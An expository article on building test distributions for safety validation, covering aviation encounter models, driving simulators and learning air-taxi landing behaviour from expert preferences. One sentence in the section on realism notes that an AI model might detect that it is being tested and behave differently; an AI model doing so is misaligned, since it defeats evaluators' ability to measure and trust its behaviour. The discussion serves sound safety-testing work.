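# Building safety test distributions from expert judgments of scenario realism

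## What a test distribution is and why realism matters

Air taxis are small aircraft, usually electric, that take off and land vertically and carry a few passengers on short trips. They will share low airspace with helicopters, drones and light aeroplanes, so they need a collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues a warning when one comes too close. Civil aviation authorities require safety studies of such equipment before anyone relies on it, and those studies use simulation heavily. A simulation needs a description of how air taxis fly near other aircraft, but flight records can't provide one because few air taxis are flying yet.

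Collision avoidance equipment for electric vertical take-off aircraft is further along than the traffic itself. Rorie and Schmitz (2023) describe ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) newest family of collision avoidance systems. Its designers have tuned it for both present-day helicopters and electric vertical take-off aircraft still in development. EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical standards for aviation, released a draft performance standard for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

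AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a trade press review of electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, reports that no air taxi had an FAA type certificate by December 2026 and that nobody had bought a ticket for one that year. Two developers, Archer Aviation and Beta Technologies, do hold special FAA certificates to carry passengers in limited areas, according to Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026). China has gone furthest. The company EHang has completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei, according to 闫's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). But the Hefei aircraft fly a fixed sightseeing route that ends where it began, according to 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行* (2026), a local news report. Records of these loops over a park reveal little about how air taxis will converge on a busy rooftop while a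 helicopter crosses below.

In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) addressed this problem when even less data was available. They proposed replacing the missing records with the judgment of an expert, who looks at pairs of simulated behaviours and picks the more realistic one. Whether that can work depends on what a safety test needs from its scenarios.

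### Scenarios and the failure rate

A scenario is one specific sequence of events in which engineers test a system. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from simulations at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. One aircraft turns left and climbs from 2,100 to 2,900 feet while another descends through a 270-degree right turn. Just over 200 seconds in, they pass about 100 feet apart vertically and 460 feet horizontally.

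The system under test is the one whose safety is being measured, such as collision avoidance software, a driverless car or an AI model. A failure is an outcome that the engineers have defined in advance as unacceptable. For two aircraft, it might be a near mid-air collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines this as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The Lincoln Laboratory encounter is right at the edge of that definition.

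A test distribution is the set of scenarios a test can draw, with the probability of drawing each. Write p(x) for the probability of scenario x, and let F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then the expected value of F over scenarios drawn from p:

failure rate = E[F(x)], x drawn from p = sum over all x of p(x) × F(x)

For continuous quantities such as speed and angle, an integral replaces the sum. In practice, the engineers draw many scenarios from p, run the system in each and report the fraction that ended in failure.

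We can determine F(x) by running the scenario in a simulator and checking whether the aircraft get too close. But p(x) is a fact about the airspace and the people and machines in it, so running the system can't determine it.

### Why rare failures need so many scenarios

Time, cost and danger limit flight tests to a few situations, as Kochenderfer and colleagues point out, and near-collisions in real traffic are too rare to serve as the whole test set. The researchers therefore use an encounter model, a probabilistic model that generates the flight paths of aircraft passing close to each other. They draw millions of encounters from it, and a parallel computer can process several million in hours.

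Tests need so many encounters because failures can be rare. If a system fails in 6 of every 100,000 encounters, a test of 10,000 will more likely than not record no failures. To estimate the failure rate to within about 10%, engineers need roughly 100 failures, which means simulating about 1.7 million encounters. If they only want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the number of encounters they need, all without a failure, is about 3 divided by that limit. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 encounters.

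The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) starts from New York's 13,437 taxis, which together drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless car would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash before its makers could be 95% confident that it matches the taxi drivers. The taxi fleet takes about five months to drive that far. Koopman and Wagner call even these distances optimistic. Their stated assumptions include representative testing, meaning that the test miles resemble the miles the car will later drive.

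### A worked example: steep approaches

How much hangs on that assumption is easy to see with invented figures. Suppose a collision avoidance system fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary approaches and in 1 of every 1,000 steep ones. If 5% of approaches are steep, the failure rate is

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 5.95 in 100,000.

Now suppose the engineers have no records and build a test distribution in which only 1% of approaches are steep. They will measure

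0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1.99 in 100,000.

The same system looks three times safer, and nobody has changed a line of its code.

More simulation does not help. A billion runs will give an answer closer to 1.99 than a million will, with a smaller margin of error, but 1.99 is the wrong number. The mistake is that the test contains too few steep approaches. Inspecting individual scenarios would not expose this, because each steep approach in the test might match a real one in every detail of speed and descent.

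A wrong share can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival system is worse on ordinary approaches, failing in 2 of every 100,000, but better on steep ones, failing in 1 of every 2,000. If 5% of approaches are steep, the rival fails in 4.4 of every 100,000, compared with 5.95 for the first system. If 1% are steep, the rival fails in 2.48, compared with 1.99. The ranking changes when steep approaches make up about 2% of the total, so an airline choosing between the two would need to know whether its own share is above or below that.

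Requiring good performance on every kind of approach, whatever its share, is sound practice, but it cannot replace a failure rate. Approaches can always be divided into narrower kinds, by wind, load or the path of the other aircraft, and if the system fails anywhere, a fine enough division will contain a kind in which it always fails. Corso and colleagues note that for many applications nobody can design a system that never violates a safety requirement, and that the probability of failure is then a useful measure. If the engineers in the example knew nothing about the share of steep approaches, they could say only that the failure rate lies between 1 and 100 in 100,000.

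### Estimating how often, and finding out what

People run safety tests to estimate how often a system will fail or to find out what can make it fail. Only estimation needs a realistic distribution, because the distribution p enters the formula for failure probability directly. Estimation is also what regulators care about when they decide whether to accept a system. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) calls it an important step in certification.

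Clever sampling reduces the number of simulations needed, but engineers still need p. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), at NASA's Ames Research Center, write that direct sampling cannot effectively analyse rare failures. A common remedy is importance sampling, in which engineers deliberately draw dangerous scenarios too often, then multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the inflated probability they used. In the example, they could make half of all approaches steep. They would then expect about 50 failures on steep approaches in 100,000 runs, whereas direct sampling would produce about 6 failures of any kind. To calculate the failure rate, they multiply each steep failure by 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, if they believe 5% of real approaches are steep, and by one fiftieth if they believe 1% are. The same simulations therefore give 5.95 or 1.99 failures per 100,000 approaches, depending on which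 share the engineers assume.

Finding out what can fail requires much less information. An engineer who discovers that the system fails on steep approaches can start on a repair whether those approaches make up 5% of traffic or 1%. Corso and colleagues call the search for any failure falsification, and it needs no probabilities. They treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, which needs a probability model to compare how likely failures are but doesn't need their absolute frequencies.

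Even so, the search needs to produce plausible scenarios. An unconstrained algorithm will find failures that designers could not prevent and that would never happen in flight, such as an intruding aircraft that jumps 300 feet sideways between two radar readings. Someone then has to examine and discard each one. Worse, designers may tune the system in response to these failures and cause more false alarms in ordinary traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues observe that pilots lose confidence in a system that raises too many false alarms. Researchers therefore constrain the search. For example, Corso and colleagues cite a driving study that penalises simulated road users for breaking traffic laws.

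The same simulations can be used to find failures and to estimate their probability. Moss and colleagues built a single procedure that does both. But a long list of failures is not evidence of a high failure rate, and engineers can measure a low rate without having found everything that can go wrong.

### Four things called realism

Engineers use the word "realistic" for several properties that can come apart.

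The weakest sense of realism is physical possibility. An approach is realistic in this sense if an aircraft could fly it, which means that the accelerations stay within what the rotors can deliver and the aircraft does not pass through the ground. A simulator with decent flight dynamics enforces this automatically. This standard rules out very little, since an air taxi could fly backwards for half a minute before landing.

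A pilot who watched that landing would object that it was implausible. Katz and colleagues collect judgments of plausibility when they ask an expert to choose the behaviour that "appears more realistic". Plausibility depends on the judge as well as on the scenario. An experienced helicopter pilot has seen thousands of landings, but none by an air taxi, and may expect the new aircraft to fly like a helicopter in ways that it will not.

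Another kind of realism is frequency in operation, which means that scenarios appear in the test set as often as they occur in real use. Unlike the other properties, it belongs to the whole collection, not to individual scenarios. If 5% of real approaches are steep, a collection in which only 1% are steep is unrealistic. Estimating a failure rate requires this kind of realism, and choosing plausible scenarios does not guarantee it. An expert may find an ordinary approach and a steep one equally believable even though the ordinary one is nineteen times as common, and may reject as absurd a mistake that pilots make a few times a year.

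Last, a scenario may be indistinguishable from the real thing, so that an observer cannot tell a simulated track from a recorded one. A collision avoidance system hardly needs this, because it computes the same warning from the same positions and speeds whether they come from a radar or a file. A crude simulation is enough as long as it gets the relevant quantities right. Indistinguishability matters much more when the system under test might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as an AI model might.

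Published requirements tend not to distinguish physical possibility from frequency. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* introduces the main American collection of encounter models. It requires a model to reflect realistic flight dynamics, which is a matter of physical possibility. It also requires the model to be built on operational data and to cover a representative period, which are matters of frequency. For conventional aircraft, the same radar recordings can meet all these requirements, so the difference seldom causes trouble, but it does for air taxis. The overview, from around 2020, has a table of the model to use for each pairing of aircraft types, and every pairing that involves an air taxi contains a question mark.

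Engineers can get a test distribution in three ways. They can fit one to records of operation, as the radar-based encounter models do for conventional aircraft. They can have an algorithm search for scenarios in which the system fails. Adaptive stress testing does this by looking for the most likely path to failure, so it needs a probability model from another source. Or they can ask experts what realistic behaviour looks like and infer a distribution from the answers, as Katz and colleagues did for air-taxi landings.

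## Test distributions built from recorded traffic

Where many aircraft already fly, engineers can learn how they behave by counting what they do in recorded traffic. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did this for American airspace after the FAA and the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security asked it for new encounter models in 2006. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the resulting models, which generate pairs of aircraft in the last minute or so before a possible collision, assuming that air traffic control and all other safeguards have already failed to keep them apart.

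### From radar tracks to probability tables

About 130 radars across the United States supplied the raw data, reporting each aircraft's position every 5 or 12 seconds. The researchers joined the reports into tracks, merged tracks of the same aircraft from different radars, discarded tracks with too few reports and interpolated the rest. From each track they calculated the model's variables: airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate (how fast the aircraft climbs or descends), turn rate, altitude layer and airspace class (the regulatory category of the surrounding air).

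They then sorted the values into bins. *Due Regard Encounter Model* (Griffith, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) lists the bins for a later Lincoln Laboratory model, which covers drones flying over the ocean. Vertical rate has nine bins, and the middle one runs from a descent of 400 feet per minute to a climb of 400.

Both models treat flight as a Markov process, so the probabilities for the next moment depend only on the present state. A full list of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other would have far more entries than anyone could estimate from the tracks. The seven variables of the ocean model have 6, 7, 5, 6, 5, 9 and 7 bins, which makes 396,900 combinations. Three of the variables (vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration) take a new value each second and have 315 combinations between them, so the list would need about 125 million probabilities.

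A dynamic Bayesian network reduces this number. It is a diagram of the variables at one moment and the next, with an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Each variable's probability table covers only the combinations of values of the variables whose arrows point to it. In the Lincoln Laboratory model for aircraft flying without air traffic control, the next vertical rate depends on the current vertical rate, the airspace class and the altitude layer.

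The researchers let the data decide which arrows to draw. They gave each candidate network a Bayesian score, based on the relation

P(network | data) ∝ P(network) × P(data | network).

The last term is an average over all the ways of filling in the network's tables. Adding an arrow multiplies the number of rows, and most ways of filling the new rows fit the data badly, so the average falls unless the link is real and there is enough data to reveal it. For the ocean model, Griffith and colleagues started with every variable connected and removed one arrow at a time, keeping a removal if it raised the score, until every further removal lowered it. For the model of aircraft without air traffic control, a network with no arrows would have needed 16 parameters, and a fully connected network would have needed hundreds of thousands. The network with the best score has 9,296.

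Filling in the tables is then a matter of counting. Take an aircraft between 1,200 and 3,000 feet, in a given airspace class, that is descending at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute. Suppose the tracks contain 10,000 seconds that fit this description, and the engineers look at what happened one second later in each case. With invented counts, the row might look like this:

| Vertical rate one second later | Count | Probability |
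|---|---|---|
| Descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute | 100 | 0.01 |
| Descending at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute | 9,600 | 0.96 |
| Within 400 feet per minute of level flight | 300 | 0.03 |
| Climbing faster than 400 feet per minute | 0 | 0 |

To generate a flight, a computer first draws a starting state, one variable after another in the order of the arrows. It then draws a random number for each second and looks up the result. With this row, a simulated aircraft has a 4% chance each second of leaving its rate of descent, so it holds that rate for 25 seconds on average. It is just as likely to level off in the next second after descending for two seconds as after two minutes, although a pilot descending to a chosen altitude levels off on reaching it.

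If the engineers leave the zero in the last row, no simulated aircraft will ever go from this descent to a climb within a second. They can instead add an imaginary count to every row, which is one form of what statisticians call a prior. One extra count in each of the four rows would give the sudden climb a probability of 1 in 10,004, but that number depends on the modeller's choice of count, because the radar recorded no such event.

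### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

Lincoln Laboratory built separate models for two kinds of encounter. In a correlated encounter, both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller has probably noticed the conflict and told a pilot to turn or climb, so the movements of the two aircraft are related. The model must therefore describe both aircraft jointly, with extra variables for the angle of approach and the distance between them at their closest point. Its counts can come only from recordings of actual close encounters.

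Recorded encounters between aircraft were scarce when the early models were built. The first American model, which the research organisation MITRE developed in 1984, drew on 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites and represented only vertical motion. Its successors, from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European agency Eurocontrol, drew on 2,387 encounters from six sites. They added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, so an aircraft that began to descend could not climb again. Lincoln Laboratory later collected about 400,000 encounters in nine months, or roughly 1,600 a day. A type of encounter that occurs once in every 1,000 would appear about twice among the 2,387 encounters and 400 times in Lincoln Laboratory's data.

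In an uncorrelated encounter, two aircraft meet by chance and no controller intervenes. For these encounters, the researchers could model each aircraft separately and pair them afterwards, so they needed recordings of ordinary flying but not of close encounters. They used a week of data from December 2007 and another from June 2008, which together contained 74,000 flight hours by aircraft under visual flight rules, whose pilots avoid other aircraft by sight.

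Even with perfect records of individual flights, pairing them at random doesn't quite reproduce the proportions in which encounters occur, because fast aircraft meet more of the others. Griffith and colleagues correct for this by imagining a cylinder around one aircraft and calculating V, the volume of air it sweeps through each second relative to the other aircraft. They multiply the result of each simulated encounter by V divided by the average V. Suppose half the pairs close at 100 knots and half at 300, and the cylinder presents the same area to both. The slow pairs get a weight of 0.5 and the fast ones 1.5. If near mid-air collisions follow in 1 of every 1,000 slow encounters and 3 of every 1,000 fast ones, the corrected rate is 2.5 per 1,000, while a plain average would give 2.

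### Judgment in models built from data

People made several of the important decisions in these models, including which variables to use. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that including an irrelevant variable wastes data, while omitting a relevant one obscures differences that matter. They added airspace class, which earlier models lacked, because aircraft climb and descend more near airports. In those earlier models, engineers had also used judgment to choose most of the links between variables.

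The distribution also depends on what researchers leave out. The researchers excluded formation flights, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways and flights in special-use airspace from the correlated data. Griffith and colleagues, who worked from position reports a minute apart, discarded any altitude that differed from the previous one by more than 10,000 feet. This rule sensibly removes faulty reports, but it would also remove a real plunge of that size.

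The models for gliders, balloons and other unconventional aircraft rest on a larger assumption, that the recorded tracks represent each type of aircraft in general. Many of these aircraft carry no transponder, and radar tracks of them are poor, so the researchers gathered more than 96,000 tracks, many of which pilots had posted online, often as competition entries. They pointed out that the cruising speeds and sink rates agree closely with what the aircraft should achieve. This is good evidence that the tracks are physically realistic, but weaker evidence of how often each kind of flying occurs, because a pilot competing for distance has reasons to fly differently from one flying for leisure. Voluntary uploads also cannot show how many gliders are in the air at a time.

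No model covers encounters between two aircraft on instrument flight plans over the ocean, because the available data do not show them in enough detail. Griffith and colleagues advise anyone who needs to model them to rely on "best assumptions about aircraft behavior" and to borrow from similar models.

### Small drones and maps

Small commercial drones fall between aircraft with plentiful flight records and aircraft with none. Hobbyists once uploaded logs of more than 75,000 flights to a website called DroneShare, and a model of recreational flying uses them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. But in 2020 there was no public collection of tracks from commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight. Such flights were not yet routine in the United States, and operators had little duty to report them.

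Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, therefore based flight paths on what small drones are used for. A drone that inspects a railway follows the railway, so a map of railways also shows likely flight paths. The team, which included Sydney Katz, first author of the air-taxi paper, took the locations of power lines, railways and pipelines from OpenStreetMap and government datasets. A program placed waypoints directly above them and adjusted the altitude to the terrain. Across sixteen states and territories, this produced about 12.4 million waypoints for power lines, 4.8 million for railways and 0.9 million for oil pipelines.

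The paths have realistic shapes. A drone following a line across a mountainside has to climb and descend, and one following a railway beside a river has to turn, which matters if the system under test uses a radar that only covers the area ahead. But as Weinert and colleagues state, the collection represents where drones may fly, not how often they fly there. They recommend drawing from it uniformly.

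Sampling uniformly still sets the proportions of each kind of traffic. If an engineer pooled the three sets and drew waypoints uniformly, 68% of the simulated drone traffic would be inspecting power lines. That share depends on how many miles of power line there are and how much they bend, since curves need more waypoints, not on operators' schedules. Drone speeds present a similar problem, because a trade database lists manufacturers' advertised speeds but not how many drones of each type are flying. Weinert and colleagues expect to revisit the weighting of encounters as drones join ordinary air traffic.

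### Learning to simulate drivers

Road traffic has the opposite problem from drones: there are records in abundance, but simply replaying them doesn't work. A driverless car records the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it as well as its own movements. If engineers replay such a log with new software in control, the car may brake earlier than it did on the day, and the recorded driver behind will run into it because a recording cannot react. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, note that replay makes other drivers seem far too aggressive. Hand-written rules for following the car ahead have the reverse fault and make them too accommodating. (Deployment simulation, which reruns real past conversations with a new AI model, meets the same difficulty if the new model's answer no longer fits the user's next recorded message.)

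Researchers therefore train simulators on the logs. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) describes one such simulator at Waymo, the driverless-car company. The method divides motion into small standard movements, and a neural network learns to predict everyone's next movement from what has happened so far in the scene. The network serves the same purpose as the probability tables in aviation, which are built from counts. Sampling from it repeatedly produces new traffic that responds to the car under test.

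A network trained this way can still drift from human behaviour. Tian and Goel reduce the drift by generating several versions of a scene, ranking them by their distance from the recorded one and training the network to favour the closer versions. Other teams have people rank the versions.

Recordings also omit anything the recording car cannot see. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a hidden obstacle. The log contains the braking but not its cause, so a simulator trained on it may produce cars that stop for no reason. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to recognise such behaviour, using automatic checks for collisions, broken traffic rules and impossible motion. Collisions fell by 31.2% when this network guided the simulator.

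### Scoring realism against the logs

Montali and colleagues, all at Waymo, define realism by frequency: simulated road users are realistic if they match the distribution of scenarios observed in real driving. This is difficult to measure because each recorded situation has only one recorded future. Their benchmark therefore gives a simulator about one second of a real scene and has it generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. It then uses those versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was.

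Suppose a car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second at one moment in the recording. If 16 of the 32 simulated versions put its speed between 8 and 9, the real speed gets a likelihood of 0.5, but if only two do, it gets 0.06. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page that sets out the current rules, lists ten such measures of motion, distance from other road users and position on the road, and a weighted average combines them into one score. The 2023 version had nine measures and gave double weight to collisions and to leaving the road.

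In 2023 the benchmark's best entry scored 0.645. A simulator that copied the recorded future 32 times scored 0.722 rather than 1, because the scoring does not require events to happen at exactly the recorded moment. Scores on the 2025 version of the benchmark are higher. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for the simulator of that name, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a competing simulator at 0.7855. The measures changed between the two versions, so these higher scores do not mean that the simulators now outperform the copied recording.

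A high score is weak evidence that a simulator reproduces rare events accurately. Suppose real drivers collide in 1 of every 100,000 eight-second scenes. The 2023 test set has 44,920 scenes, so it would most likely contain no collision, and a simulator whose drivers never collide would score at least as well on collisions as one with the correct rate. Several teams in 2023 designed their simulators to avoid collisions, which Montali and colleagues describe as trimming the tail of the distribution, because some real drivers are distracted. Some entries deleted simulated futures that contained a crash, which could hide crashes caused by the car under test.

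A good realism score also doesn't guarantee that the simulated drivers are careful enough. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard simulator scored 0.7647 for realism with a collision rate of 4.7%. An engineer who used it to measure a failure rate of a few in 100,000 would first have to separate the crashes caused by the car from the many more caused by the simulator. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) concludes that the field has no agreed working definition of realistic simulation.

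### What standards and regulators require

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that a vehicle's automated functions can cause even when nothing has broken. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers must test the hazardous scenarios they know of and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. The tests must cover the scenarios that the system "can reasonably be expected to encounter during its lifetime".

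This wording determines which scenarios belong in the test, but not their proportions. The proportions matter when a manufacturer has to show that a rate is low enough. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers covered 100 billion kilometres a year and had 200,000 such collisions (invented figures), the limit would be one false braking per 500,000 kilometres. Driving about 1.5 million kilometres without one would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. Test drives on typical routes encounter scenarios in realistic proportions, but in simulation somebody has to set those proportions. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of test driving and found none that could fully replace it, even though the same calculation requires infeasible distances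 for highly automated vehicles.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel text calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and for monitoring once the vehicles are in use (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

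The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July for notification to member countries, which have six months from the notification to object. The objection period therefore runs until late January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start.

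### What records cannot supply

Traffic records describe the period when they were collected. When Lincoln Laboratory began its work, the American models in use were more than a decade old, and regional jets, closer vertical spacing at high altitude and denser traffic had since changed the airspace. New data can correct the models after such changes happen. Weinert and colleagues treat encounters with small drones as uncorrelated because no automated traffic service for drones was operating, but they point out that this may change. If such a service starts to direct drones away from other aircraft, their movements will become correlated and the assumption may fail.

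Very rare events are harder to capture, because recording for longer adds so few examples. Encounter models make up for the shortage of near-collisions by recombining ordinary movements, but this works only if the network has the right arrows between variables. Suppose a sharp turn and a sudden loss of speed each occur in 1 of every 1,000 flights. If the network doesn't link them, directly or through other variables, the model will combine them once in a million flights. If engine trouble can cause both, the true figure might be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The Bayesian score favours leaving out an arrow when there are too few data to support it, and rare coincidences provide very few. For driving, Montali and colleagues suggest searching the recordings for more close calls or generating difficult situations artificially. Either would provide more data for training a simulator, but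 generating situations would not show how often they occur.

A vehicle that has not entered service has no recorded traffic to count. Maps helped with drones because a drone inspecting a railway has to follow the track. A map can show where an air taxi will land, but not how steeply it will descend or when it will slow down, so Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer used an expert's comparisons for these.

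## Turning an expert's comparisons into a scenario generator

An encounter model needs a probability for every movement an aircraft might make next. The radar-based models can have thousands of parameters, far more than an expert could supply. An expert who only says which of two behaviours looks more realistic gives at most one bit of information per answer, so estimating thousands of parameters would take thousands of answers.

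Katz and colleagues reduced the problem to three numbers. They assumed that air taxis land roughly as if their pilots or autopilots were trying to limit a few things, such as hard braking and high speed close to the ground. The expert's answers determine how much weight each of these gets. A computer then finds the way of flying that keeps the weighted total lowest and adds some random variation.

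Other researchers have used comparisons to learn a rule for behaviour directly, without first learning costs. Katz and colleagues chose to learn the costs because that means finding fewer numbers and makes it easier for engineers to build in what they already know.

### The landing as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task that requires a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores each action in each state. As in the radar-based models, "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

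Collision avoidance engineers already knew Markov decision processes well. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the FAA's ACAS X family uses one. The states describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the actions are the advisories the system can give a pilot. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. The 2019 paper uses the same mathematics to generate flights for testing such a system.

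Katz and colleagues modelled air taxis below 500 feet, where they expect them to be taking off or landing, and worked out the landing case in full. The state has four variables:

| State variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Altitude above the ground | 50 |
| Vertical rate | 4 |
| Ground speed | 15 |
| Previous action | 16 |

Multiplying these gives 48,000 states. At each time step, the air taxi takes one of four vertical accelerations and one of four horizontal ones (each set includes zero), which gives 16 possible actions.

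The state includes the previous action because calculating jerk, the change in acceleration that passengers feel as a jolt, takes two successive accelerations. A Markov process has no memory beyond its state, so the state has to include the earlier acceleration.

The transitions are deterministic: ordinary kinematics gives the air taxi's next speed and altitude from its current speed and acceleration. In the model behind ACAS X, by contrast, the other aircraft accelerates at random. In the landing model, all the variation between flights from the same starting point comes from a later step.

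The grid is coarse, with only four vertical rates, because the computer has to solve the process twice for every question put to the expert. The state also omits heading, wind, distance to the landing pad and other aircraft. The model can therefore vary how steeply and how fast an air taxi descends, but it cannot generate a turn or an approach that the pilot breaks off because the pad is occupied.

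### Scoring a landing

The reward function has five parameters. Katz and colleagues set two of them by hand and left three for the expert's answers to determine:

| What the parameter scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Landing | 10,000 |
| Flying backwards | −0.1 |
| Jerk | learned |
| Speed near the ground | learned |
| Acceleration | learned |

The three learned weights are positive and sum to 1. Each multiplies a negative quantity, so a larger weight means a heavier penalty. The expert is settling a trade-off, because with a fixed sum, jerk can count for more only if speed near the ground or acceleration counts for less. Any two weights determine the third, so the possible combinations fit in a flat triangle. At each corner, only one of the three quantities matters.

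The penalty for speed near the ground applies below 50 feet. Before weighting, it is

−min(speed / altitude, 1,000),

where speed combines the vertical and horizontal motion. An air taxi moving at 10 feet per second incurs no penalty at 60 feet, a penalty of 0.25 at 40 feet and a penalty of 2 at 5 feet. The cap of 1,000 prevents the division from producing enormous numbers just above the ground. Katz and colleagues also recommend scaling the three quantities to similar sizes, so that the weights are comparable.

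The landing reward is fixed at 10,000, which outweighs the penalties that a landing incurs, so every policy the computer finds ends on the ground, whatever the three weights are. Without this reward, the best policy would be never to land. An air taxi hovering at 300 feet has no acceleration or jerk and is too high for the speed penalty to apply, so it would score zero, while any real landing would score less. With the reward, the expert therefore never has to choose between two flights that fail to land, and no question is used to establish the obvious point that an air taxi should land.

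Katz and colleagues added a small penalty for flying backwards because some simulated air taxis in early tests slowed down so much that they began to reverse. Both fixed values are human judgments about realistic flight, like the expert's answers, but those answers cannot change them.

### Finding the best action

The reward function scores one moment at a time, and the best action at any moment depends on what comes later. Braking at 200 feet costs something now but makes the last 50 feet cheaper. Value iteration is a standard way to take this into account. It calculates a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which is the total reward from taking action a now and the best available action at every later step:

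Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′. In the landing model each action leads to a single next state, so the sum has only one term. (Many versions multiply the second part by a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Katz and colleagues include such a factor in their definition of the process but not in this equation.)

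Each Q in the equation depends on other values of Q. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe how to solve for them by starting with every value at zero and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

In a small invented example, an air taxi starts high and fast. If it brakes, it receives a penalty of 2 and becomes low and slow. If it holds its speed, it receives no penalty and becomes low and fast. Landing then brings a penalty of 1 from the slow state or 5 from the fast one, and a reward of 10 rather than 10,000 to keep the figures small.

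| State and action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and slow: touch down | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Low and fast: touch down | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| High and fast: brake | 0 | −2 | 7 |
| High and fast: hold speed | 0 | 0 | 5 |

After one round, holding speed looks better than braking in the high state because the calculation covers only one step. The second round adds the value of the next state, which makes braking worth −2 + 9 = 7 and holding speed worth 0 + 5 = 5. The best policy is therefore to brake, and a third round would change nothing.

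If the penalty for braking were 5 instead of 2, braking would be worth 4, and the best policy would be to hold speed and accept a harder touchdown. Changing the weights can change the flights in this way. In the full model, the computer repeats the calculation for 768,000 combinations of state and action. Katz and colleagues picked the available accelerations so that even small changes in the weights would lead to different policies, because an expert can't choose between two sets of weights that produce the same landings.

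### What the expert sees

The computer prepares a pairwise query by choosing two sets of weights that are still plausible and whose comparison should be informative. It solves the Markov decision process for each set to get two policies, simulates flights under both policies from the same randomly drawn starting states, and plots the two sets of flights. The expert picks the set of flights that looks more realistic. Companion code by Katz, LeBihan and Kochenderfer includes a notebook for running the whole procedure interactively.

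Earlier work on learning from comparisons mostly showed people two single trajectories. That is reasonable for a robot with one task, but an encounter model has to behave realistically from many starting points. Suppose one policy penalises mainly acceleration and the other mainly speed near the ground. If an air taxi is already descending slowly, the two policies may produce almost the same landing, so an expert who saw only that start would have little basis for choosing between them. If it arrives fast, the first policy might keep much of its speed until late while the second brakes early. An expert who saw only that start might reject a policy that works well everywhere else.

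Both policies start from the same states so that any difference between the plots comes from the policies. If one set happened to contain more fast arrivals, the expert might reject it for that reason alone.

The flights also look sensible because each one is the best possible under some set of weights. A computer could instead search all possible movements for the pair of flights whose comparison would reveal most about the weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues) shows a problem with this approach in a driving simulator. In one option a car repeatedly crashed into another vehicle, and in the other it left the road and reversed. A driver's choice between them might well reveal something about how much collisions matter compared with staying on the road, but asking which is more realistic would make little sense.

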